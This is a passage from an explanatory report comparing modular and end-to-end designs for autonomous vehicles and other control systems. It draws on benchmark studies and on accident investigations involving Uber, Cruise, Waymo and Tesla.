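The constant c sets the speed of adaptation, and K_e and K_s are fixed weights. The signal y_e grows and raises the gain k when the rocket responds too sluggishly, while y_s grows and lowers k when the commands contain rapid oscillations. The last term, leakage, returns k to 1, which restores the conventional controller. This design flew on the uncrewed Artemis I launch in November 2022 and worked as intended. But the flight stayed within expectations, so it provides little evidence of how the controller would cope with an emergency.

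### A healthy sensor that the controller learns to distrust

The NASA controllers learned how hard to push. An integrated controller may also learn how far to trust its sensors, and its goal can corrupt what it learns. In the standard active-inference controller for robot arms, the variance σ_y sets how closely the belief μ follows the reading y. If engineers do not know the sensor's noise in advance, the controller can choose the σ_y that minimises free energy. The terms that contain it are

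(y − μ)²/(2σ_y) + ½ ln σ_y,

and their sum is smallest at

σ_y = (y − μ)².

Baioumy and colleagues point out that the goal has already biased the belief with which each reading is compared. The squared difference between the reading and the belief, averaged over many readings, therefore equals the true noise variance plus the square of the bias.

In the previous section's example, an obstacle holds a joint at 0 while its goal is 1 radian. If the prior variance stays at 0.1 and the sensor variance also starts at 0.1, the belief settles at 0.5 and the controller learns a sensor variance of 0.25. It then gives the sensor less weight, and the belief moves to 0.71. That raises the learned variance to 0.51, which moves the belief to 0.84. The belief eventually settles at 0.89, close to the goal, although the sensor has been correct throughout.

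If both variances start at 1 instead, the same process ends up relying entirely on the sensor, so the result depends on how firmly the designer set the prior. The estimate is also accurate if the arm starts at its goal, so a test in that position would miss the fault. Baioumy and colleagues note that engineers can use the learned value to tune the controller, but the value then reflects both sensor noise and how aggressively the arm acts, and a fault detector that treats it as noise alone will misjudge the sensor.

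Engineers can avoid this by measuring the noise before deployment and fixing σ_y, or by moving the goal out of the state estimate. The goal cannot distort the precision that a separate estimator learns, but a wrong model of motion still can, because the estimator will treat the model's errors as sensor noise.

### Which safeguards need separate modules

Engineers can freeze the estimator while the controller adapts only if the two are separate. Freezing the estimator rules out the spiral of distrust and gives engineers a fixed standard for judging the changing controller. It would not have saved the X-15, where only the controller's gains changed. An adapting controller can also take a frozen estimator into unfamiliar situations. If the planner learns to pass parked vans more closely, the detector has to recognise people from angles that its test images may not include.

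Bounds on parameters work in both modular and integrated designs, but only if engineers know which values are safe. Early versions of the Space Launch System's controller kept the gain k between 0.5 and 2, a range that VanZwieten and colleagues matched to the stability margins of the conventional controller. The MH-96 also limited its gain, but in some flight conditions the limit was far above the safe level. For a driving network with millions of weights, nobody knows a safe range for each one, so a limit on the car's actions is more practical.

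Deliberate probing does not need separation either, and a shared belief model can judge when a probe is worthwhile. But the probe must be large enough. In the crosswind example, the steering commands must vary by more than 10 centimetres either side of their average to keep the estimate above 0.5. Varying them by 20 centimetres gives an estimate of about 0.8 but makes the car weave 10 centimetres either side of its path. A learner with a term for wind could use much smaller movements, which is a good reason to improve the model before adding probes.

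Offline retraining with release tests requires only that the parameters stay fixed between releases, so a company can use it for an end-to-end network. Separate modules can reduce the retesting, though retraining may still break something that used to work. The feedback loop remains, because the new training data come from the old version's driving, and a fleet that keeps well away from buses will record few close passes. But new data change the car's driving only at each release, and engineers can stop a bad version before it reaches the road. The main drawback is that the car cannot learn about today's ice or worn brakes. A maker can reduce this problem by letting the car update its estimates of a few physical quantities, such as tyre grip, within bounds that engineers have tested in advance.

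## Whether errors grow between modules or inside one network

A car that learns how well its tyres grip must pass that estimate to its planner. If it passes only a single figure, the planner cannot allow for the error in the estimate. Supporters of integrated designs argue that such errors build up along a chain of modules. Opponents answer that a single network also makes errors, and that engineers find these harder to locate.

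### A threshold that hides a pedestrian

Suppose a perception module gives a probability of 0.3 that a pedestrian is in the lane, but passes on only objects with a probability above 0.5. The planner receives an empty list and drives on. If a collision costs 100 and braking costs 1, driving on has an expected cost of

0.3 × 100 = 30,

which is thirty times the cost of braking. Both modules have worked as designed. The fault is in the threshold, because with these costs, as in the bus example, braking is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if braking cost half as much as hitting someone.

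Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.01, but no single threshold suits every decision. When the car is far away, it can slow down gently at a cost of 1. Close up, only an emergency stop will do, and that might cost 20 because the driver behind may not react in time. An emergency stop is then worthwhile only if the chance of a pedestrian is above 20 percent. A planner that receives only the label "pedestrian" can't distinguish a 2 percent chance from a 90 percent one. If perception passes on the 0.3, the planner can apply the threshold that fits the situation, which removes the error while keeping the two modules separate.

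A threshold can also discard weak evidence that would be strong if combined. Suppose someone is present in 1 percent of such scenes, and each camera image is three times as likely if someone is there as if nobody is. One image raises the probability to 3 percent. Five independent images raise it to 71 percent, because they multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 3⁵, or 243. A detector that judges each image separately and discards any detection below 50 percent reports all five times that nobody is there. Real images share the same poor light and the same dark coat, so the probability should rise more slowly than in this example.

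Passing the probability to the planner helps only if it is about right. When the network outputs 0.3, someone should be there in three out of ten such cases. If it outputs 0.005 in those cases instead, the planner keeps the car moving with or without a threshold. Engineers can check the accuracy of these probabilities on recorded scenes if the network has an output they can read as a probability.

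### How 20 centimetres become 1.8 metres

Some errors grow even when no module discards anything. Suppose perception measures a pedestrian's position twice, half a second apart, with a typical error of 20 centimetres each time. The prediction module assumes a constant speed and extrapolates three seconds ahead. If x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements, it predicts

x₂ + 3 × (x₂ − x₁) / 0.5 = 7x₂ − 6x₁,

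and the typical error of that prediction is 0.2 × √(7² + 6²), or about 1.8 metres. If the predicted position is one metre short of the car's path, the pedestrian still has a nearly 30 percent chance of having reached it. A planner that receives only the predicted position leaves no margin for this.

A joint network given only those two measurements would be just as uncertain, because the error comes from extrapolating, not from the boundary between modules. An actual joint network may still do better because it also has the images, which can show that the pedestrian has turned to look at the car. Kapse illustrates error propagation with a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong plan and perhaps a collision. This example doesn't favour either design, since a single network that misreads the light can cause the same collision.

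Errors also grow over time, because each action changes what the system observes next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that this can be severe for a system that learns by imitation. Suppose a network copies a human driver, errs in one decision per thousand, and makes a hundred decisions in ten seconds. If it recovered at once from every error, it would make 0.1 wrong decisions on average. If the first error instead takes it into a situation that its training data do not cover, and every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 5. The average number of wrong decisions can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Separating perception from planning does not prevent this if the planner learned by imitation.

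### A belief interface in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, around the kind of interface that the pedestrian example calls for. It is a successor to the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs airliner pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still describes TCAS as the system in current commercial operation, so ACAS X is better evidence that such a design is practical than that it has a long safety record.

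ACAS X has a tracker and a decision table. The tracker combines readings from several sensors into a probability distribution over the positions and velocities of both aircraft. The table gives a penalty for each possible instruction in each state. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), there are 16 possible instructions, plus the option of staying silent. Engineers compute the table in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and low for disturbing the pilots.

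The design treats two kinds of uncertainty in different places. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains, the table already allows for uncertainty about what will happen after an instruction, while the system deals with uncertainty about the present state when it looks up the costs. In the version that Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory described in 2012, it averages them:

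cost(a) = Σ b(s) × C(s, a),

where b(s) is the tracker's probability for state s and C(s, a) is the table's cost for instruction a in that state. Suppose the other aircraft is flying level with a probability of 0.7 and descending towards this one with a probability of 0.3. If silence costs 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, and an instruction to descend costs 1 in both, the averages are 30 and 1, as they were for the pedestrian. A system that looked up only the likelier state would stay silent.

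Averaging approximates full planning on a belief. It scores each instruction as if all uncertainty would vanish at the next step, so it never favours an action for what it would reveal. This matters little when the sensors keep reporting regardless of what the pilot does, but it would matter more for a car that has to move out from behind a van to see.

The separation also makes the system easier to change. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) reports that the rules in TCAS had become too complex to adapt easily, and that ACAS X takes a "plug and play" approach to its sources of tracking data. But ACAS X relies on the same radio signals as TCAS, and its interface cannot correct bad data, so it is also vulnerable to false messages.

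*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares TCAS and ACAS X in simulated encounters. In one, TCAS allowed a near-collision after 40 seconds and ACAS X did not. Neither system can measure how fast the other aircraft is climbing, so both must estimate it from successive altitudes. TCAS does this with a fairly simple filter, while ACAS X uses a modified Kalman filter. The researchers suggest that better tracking may explain why ACAS X gave its first instruction earlier. The two systems also have different decision logic, so this encounter does not show how much the tracker contributed. Because the test method searches for likely failures, its examples can help explain why failures happen but cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

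City streets are a harder setting. ACAS X tracks a few aircraft, most of which transmit their altitude, and it needs only a handful of numbers to describe an encounter. A self-driving car has to detect people in images, with no signal transmitted by them, and maintain probability estimates for all of them at once. ACAS X shows that engineers can pass uncertainty between separately designed parts of a safety system, but it does not show that a lookup table could represent the situations on a city street.

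### Shortcuts and ignored outputs in joint networks

A joint network can learn to choose the right action for the wrong reason. For example, in a 100-second recording of driving with ten decisions a second, the driver might brake once, for five seconds. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 998 of the 1,000 decisions, because the action changes only when the braking starts and when it stops. Another network, which brakes when it detects a pedestrian, is right in 990. The first network scores better in training, but on the road it repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake.

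Researchers call this causal confusion. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine analysed it in 2019 using the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake in response to it. They found that giving an imitating system more information could make it perform worse, even though it matched the recorded actions better. In a related fault, a stopped car fails to start again because slow cars in its training data mostly stayed slow.

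A separately trained planner can also learn such shortcuts, but its engineers have a list of its inputs and can remove past actions or the car's speed. In an end-to-end network, the images may contain the same information, since successive frames show the car slowing down. Engineers can then detect the shortcut only by testing how the network drives.

The planning part of a network may also make little use of what the perception part has found. Researchers at Nanjing University and Nvidia examined this in 2024 on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Many of these drives are simple, and the car's own motion is a good guide to where it will go next. They found that networks that also received the car's speed and similar data relied mainly on that data and underused what the cameras showed. The tests used recordings, so they don't show how often this would cause a collision.

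*Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, covers two jointly trained networks, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions that include bad weather, poor light, distorted images and broken sensors. Both networks have intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. When cameras failed, UniAD produced no detections, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of things that were not there.

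A monitor that watched for implausible objects would catch ST-P3's failure but miss UniAD's, because UniAD's output looks the same as its output on an empty road. A safety analyst would look for this ambiguity in an interface between modules, so joint training had not removed the problem of how a system represents being unable to see. A direct check on the camera signal should catch both failures.

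The thesis also gives a reason to keep intermediate outputs, even if the planner may make little use of them. Its measure of risk combines how soon an incident would occur, how close it would be and how hard the impact would be. A second program learned to use the intermediate outputs to predict how far this risk had risen above normal, and the outputs from the earliest stages gave the most useful warning. Programs trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. Such a monitor may therefore be least reliable in a failure worse than any its engineers have tried. Both networks are integrated, so the thesis cannot show whether a modular system would have coped better.

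### Eight autopilots in critical situations

One research group has tested both modular and end-to-end autopilots with the same method. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) covers four modular autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL driving simulators. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive.

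The method, CCTest, places a car where it must choose between waiting and going. The researchers first measure how quickly the car can brake and accelerate, then calculate situations in which a safe choice exists. Suppose a car at a yield sign needs 4.8 seconds to clear the crossing, and another car is approaching at 5 metres per second. The approaching car will cover 24 metres in that time, so the waiting car can safely go only if the other is at least 24 metres away. The tests vary this distance on both sides of the critical value. Any collision counts against the autopilot, because it could have avoided the collision by choosing correctly.

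In the yield sign test, InterFuser started from rest with room to leave the crossing. It drove in every time the other car was 5, 10 or 15 metres away, so both cars were in the crossing together. It also drove in every time the other car was 30 metres or more away, when this was safe. InterFuser did not give way at the shorter distances even though it has a separate safety module that adjusts the speed of the network's trajectory to allow for nearby vehicles.

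| Situation | Four end-to-end autopilots | Four modular autopilots |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait or go safely, but two sometimes left the road | All could wait or go safely, and none left the road |
| Changing lanes | Three were too cautious | One was too cautious |
| Yield sign | None waited safely | Three could wait safely |
| Traffic light | Two never waited, one always waited, one failed throughout | Three could wait or go safely |
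| Failing an easier test after passing a harder one | All four | Only Apollo |

Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of system had comparable overall failure rates and were indistinguishable in their ability to handle critical situations. However, their detailed results show that the end-to-end systems had additional faults in simple driving. LMDrive turned right at junctions where its route went straight on, and it drove through a constant red light with no other car present. Neither error has an obvious faulty message behind it, so an engineer still has to find out whether the network misread the light, misread the route or disregarded both.

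Neither the overall similarity nor these extra faults can be attributed to architecture, because the tests differed in several other ways. Li and colleagues gave the modular systems, Apollo and Autoware, an advantage by supplying them with the true state of the simulated world and detailed maps. The end-to-end networks had to interpret camera images, and all except MILE also used lidar.

Speed, by contrast, favoured the end-to-end autopilots. They never exceeded 6.5 metres per second, and Transfuser reached only 4. The modular autopilots started some tests at 20 metres per second, and Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from that speed. InterFuser needs 2.3 metres to stop from its top speed of 5 metres per second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such low speeds can conceal faults.

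The researchers also made the modular systems more repeatable by changing how Autoware schedules its tasks, switching off parallel processing in Apollo and holding random settings constant in the other two. They did not do this for the networks, and CARLA can give a network slightly different sensor data for the same scene, so they ran each test five times. In one merging test, InterFuser's five runs had four different outcomes, including a safe merge and a collision. This variation may explain some of the end-to-end systems' apparent irrationality. The researchers did not match training data or model size either, because they were testing finished systems.

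Apollo and Autoware still made unsafe decisions when they had perfect information about the cars around them, so those failures cannot have started as perception errors that grew on their way to the planner. They came from how the planner assessed the gap, the car's abilities or the traffic rules, and passing it a belief instead of a single estimate would not have prevented them. The tests don't show how often errors cross the interface, because the researchers had removed those errors.

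### Scores on the CARLA leaderboard

Most closed-loop comparisons use the CARLA leaderboard, where cars drive long routes in a simulated city. The score is

S = R × Π pᵢ^nᵢ,

where R is the percentage of the route completed, nᵢ is the number of offences of type i, and pᵢ is the penalty factor for that type. Hitting a pedestrian has a factor of 0.5, hitting a vehicle 0.6 and running a red light 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50. A car that drives faultlessly and stops for good halfway also scores 50, so the score combines danger and lack of progress in a way that no safety engineer would accept.

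Li and colleagues ran the four end-to-end autopilots on four sets of leaderboard routes. InterFuser came first on all four, with scores between 55.8 and 79.5, although it had never waited safely at the yield sign in the critical tests. Transfuser came second, despite causing 15 collisions on one set while following other vehicles. Other cars caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, but these still counted against the tested autopilot. The leaderboard routes revealed red-light offences that the critical tests had missed, since those tests concentrate on the moment when a car must decide whether to go. A developer needs both kinds of test, though neither measures the failure rate on real streets.

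An older comparison comes closer to changing one part at a time. In *Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning*, Rosero, Gomes and colleagues (2024) entered a modular system and a hybrid one in the 2023 CARLA challenge. Both used the same kind of obstacle detection, risk assessment and speed control. The modular system planned its path from a detailed map, while the hybrid had no map and used a neural network to draw its path for the next 40 metres from lidar data, camera data and route commands. To teach this network to recover from its own errors, the team added random noise to the steering on half of the training routes.

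| Leaderboard version | System | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modular, with map | 41.56 | 86.03% |
| 1 | Hybrid, no map | 35.36 | 85.01% |
| 2 | Modular, with map | 1.14 | 3.65% |
| 2 | Hybrid, no map | 1.232 | 9.55% |

On the first version, the learned planner without a map covered almost as much distance as planning with one, but collided with more vehicles. In the team's own simulations, it got round obstacles in a wider range of situations than the modular planner, which often stayed stuck behind them, but it also drove into oncoming traffic more often while doing so. Rosero and colleagues report cases in which the system had identified the situation correctly but moved too slowly to complete the manoeuvre safely. The path planner had planned a lane change that the cautious speed control could not carry out in time. These failures came from the kind of mismatch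 between working parts that Leveson warns about, not from a perception error that grew.

The comparison changes the map and the planner together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also does not test joint training, because the hybrid's perception and planning were still separate modules. On the second version of the leaderboard, both systems completed less than a tenth of the average route, and a difference of 0.09 points between them means very little. The results are also out of date. In 2024 CarLLaVA, an end-to-end network that used only a camera, won the sensor track of the challenge with a score of about 6.9. This rise of more than fivefold in a year is far larger than any gap between the 2023 designs, but the larger pretrained model may explain as much of it as joining the functions does.

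Kapse notes that the field still lacks standard benchmarks for comparing the two architectures fairly. A useful experiment would give three versions of one system the same sensors, maps, training data and number of parameters. The first would pass its planner a list of objects detected above a confidence threshold, the second would pass probabilities, and the third would train all the parts together. If passing probabilities removed most of the first version's extra collisions, the problem would be what engineers send across the interface. If only joint training removed them, it would have a benefit that a better interface could not supply. Distinguishing a collision rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 3,800 independent runs of each version.

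## What accident investigations say about architecture

Nobody has run such an experiment with cars on public roads, but investigators have reconstructed a few crashes to within a fraction of a second. Readers can use their reports to look for the step between sensing and braking that failed, then consider whether another architecture would have prevented the failure.

### Tempe: a pedestrian without a history

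On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software was modular. The perception module combined lidar, radar and camera data and gave each object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". The prediction module then used the object's earlier positions and a goal based on its label to predict its path. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the prediction module discarded the object's earlier positions.

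| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and standing still, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
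| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the woman three seconds before the software labelled her a bicycle, but the software then predicted her path as if she had just appeared. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

The software now needed to brake harder than Uber allowed, which triggered a one-second delay called action suppression. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her. When the second ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the car to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. The car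 sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, so a correct prediction then would still have let it stop in time.

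Removing the delay would have helped less than keeping the tracking history. If the car had started its hardest permitted braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph, or about 22 mph with the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. The lost history therefore looks like the more serious fault, although the delay removed the remaining margin.

### Would another design have saved her?

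The first fault was that an interface between modules carried a single label for each object. Design 2, in which modules pass beliefs, could have kept one continuous track of the pedestrian, with her earlier positions in memory, while the probabilities of "bicycle", "vehicle" and "unknown" fluctuated. Uber's simpler repair kept the separate modules and the labels but made the prediction module retain an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

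Uber also had to repair a gap in the requirements. The goals its software could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could infer such a path from a pedestrian's speed, but only if perception kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never labelled the victim as one. A belief model with the same gap would have done no better, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the likelihood of the evidence, so an explanation with a prior of zero stays at zero.

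An end-to-end network might have learned from recordings that people cross away from crosswalks. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met people doing so. It is impossible to say whether a network would have braked for this woman, at night and with a bicycle beside her. Uber's training course already prepared operators for jaywalkers, so the company knew about the hazard but had not written it into the software.

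According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system recorded no sensor failures on the trip. Uber later replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. That version contained other changes too, so the replay does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

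The strongest evidence from Tempe favours an independent checker. The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the car's sensors worked ideally, but the British research group Thatcham Research repeated the scene on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

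Uber switched off Volvo's system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because nobody had designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. An independent checker still needs an interface with the system it checks, and in this case engineers had left out the checker because the interface was difficult to build.

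### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the labels or the delay. She had spent 34 percent of her driving time on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or slow down.

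The NTSB found that what it called an inadequate safety culture contributed to the operator's distraction. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

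At least four safeguards would each probably have prevented the fatal collision or made it less severe: a tracker that kept its history, an active emergency brake, an attentive operator, or a second person in the car. Only the first two have anything to do with architecture, and an integrated network tested with one distracted operator and no emergency brake would have lacked the same protection.

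### San Francisco: the fallback that did the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence of events from Exponent's redacted report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) starts the sequence when the pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk, 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The car predicted that she would be out of its way in time and more than doubled its speed while she crossed its lane.

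At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for collisions between two other road users. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. At 2.0 seconds before impact, the robotaxi dropped its track of her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its braking command half a second later, when it detected occupied space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

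The software then had to identify the type of collision, because it was meant to stay where it was after some types and pull over out of traffic after others. It classified this one as a side impact. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

The Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian stopped early because of a false diagnosis, not because it had recognised her. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian* quotes the investigation's finding that one wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the others, and that a diagnostic program misclassified the mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that error, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

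### What the architecture contributed

As in Tempe, the software stopped representing a person because a label or track had lapsed. An estimate of the probability that the person was nearby would have worked better, because someone a car has just knocked down a few metres away is still close by, even when no sensor can find her. If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. The next stage could not make that comparison from the label "side impact".

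But a belief would have helped only if engineers had a model of where people end up after a collision. Sensing was also part of the problem, because the car's body hid much of the area beside it from the lidar. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. An end-to-end network would have needed training examples of people trapped under cars, and very few exist.

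A checker could have kept the car stopped until it had confirmed that nobody was underneath. Koopman recommends roughly this rule, together with a short wait for a remote operator. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. One of the designs that Drago and colleagues modelled also leaves the fallback unchecked. In San Francisco the car was in working order when it began the fallback, which caused further serious injuries.

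An overriding component can also create a hazard. In 2022 Cruise recalled software whose safety feature, the reflexive planner, had braked hard in the middle of a left turn to avoid a speeding oncoming vehicle. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of that kind.

Other explanations of the 2023 crash concern requirements and testing. Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly after a collision. Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", which shows how they decided what the car needed to handle. A map error also contributed, as Cruise acknowledged in its summary of Exponent's findings, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

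Road testing was unlikely to have revealed the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before the crash. At the estimated rate, 5 million miles would produce an average of 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions.

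### One subsystem or five?

Cruise attributed the defect to a single module, the Collision Detection Subsystem, in its recall filing. It recalled the software of 950 driverless vehicles and stated that, with an update to this module, the car would have stayed where it was. When Cruise filed the report, only its supervised test cars had the update, and the driverless cars were to receive it before they returned to the road. The update addresses the dragging, but not the acceleration towards a person on a crosswalk, the failure to recognise the danger from the Nissan, or the lost track.

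Koopman's account also conflicts with Cruise's claim that the first impact was unavoidable. A human driver probably could not have reacted in time, but Exponent's own calculation shows that a car that braked promptly could have avoided it. Cruise also wrote that the Nissan had thrown the woman onto the ground, while a remote operator had reported seeing her on the robotaxi's bonnet. Her position matters for the repair because Cruise described the defect as one that arises when a pedestrian is low on the ground.

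None of these accounts is fully independent. Koopman relies on reports that Cruise commissioned, and he advises readers to assume that they present the company favourably. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined how Cruise dealt with regulators, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the firm left the safety of the cars for engineers to assess. It interviewed staff and contractors but no government officials.

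The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened its own investigation. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), staff analysed 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had issued the recall and had since gone out of business. The investigation therefore did not settle its original question of whether the cars had been cautious enough around pedestrians.

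### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls concern less serious events, and together they show how a company describes its faults over time.

| Recall | What happened | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle | Wrong prediction of the towed truck's movement | Software update |
| June 2024 | An empty car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley | Low damage score for the pole, and no hard road edge on the map | Software and map updates |
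| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed | Failure to avoid some thin or hanging barriers | Software update, already installed by the end of 2024 |
| December 2025 | Cars passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing | Software that could drive on past the bus | Software update in November 2025 |

The towed-truck case involved a prediction fault, and Cruise had a similar one. One of its cars braked too late behind a bus and hit it at about 10 mph. *Why We Do AV Recalls*, published by Cruise, traced the crash to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move. Both cases involved two linked bodies pointing in different directions, so they resemble the inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that programmers working separately handled wrongly. A model that represented the link between the two bodies would probably have helped in either a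 modular or an integrated design.

The telephone pole collision, by contrast, came from an error in the damage score, which set how heavily the planner weighed hitting the pole. The existence of a score implies that the software had detected the pole, so better sensors would have changed little. Giving the planner a full probability distribution over the pole's position would not have corrected the error either, because a planner with the wrong damage scores can still choose wrongly when its position estimates are perfect. Engineers could correct the score directly because it was a separate number, whereas in an end-to-end network they would have had to change the training.

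The failures involving gates and chains are harder to diagnose from outside. A thin chain returns few laser points, so the sensors may have missed it. The software may equally have detected the chain and dismissed it as unimportant, as it did the pole, or the tests may have included too few such barriers.

School buses are large, yellow and have flashing lights, and traffic law is clear about what a driver must do, so a missing or badly tested requirement is a likelier cause of the violations than poor sensors. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the November update, which suggests that the first repair did not cover every situation. Waymo's validation layer is supposed to test trajectories against traffic law. The public description of the recall does not show whether the layer was not yet in these cars, lacked the rule, or relied on the same misreading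 of the bus.

In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation of the school bus cases. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. That question concerns the car's speed while the SUV still blocked its view of the child, so braking quickly once the child was visible does not answer it.

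### Tesla and the limits of an outside view

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic-law violations such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. By December NHTSA had counted about 80. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

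The most obvious explanation for crashes in reduced visibility is the sensors. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, and glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar in the same way. The choice of sensors is separate from the choice to use one network. Waymo feeds camera, lidar and radar data into one jointly trained model, and a modular car with only cameras would face the same glare as a Tesla. The software may also fail to detect that its view is poor or warn the driver too late, or the driver may have stopped paying attention.

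An outsider can infer little from the complaints about red lights. Some Tesla owners complained that the car's screen had displayed the wrong colour for the light. In a modular car this would be good evidence of a perception error, but in Tesla's network the steering and braking may not depend on what the screen displays. For the same reason, a correct display would not rule out a perception error.

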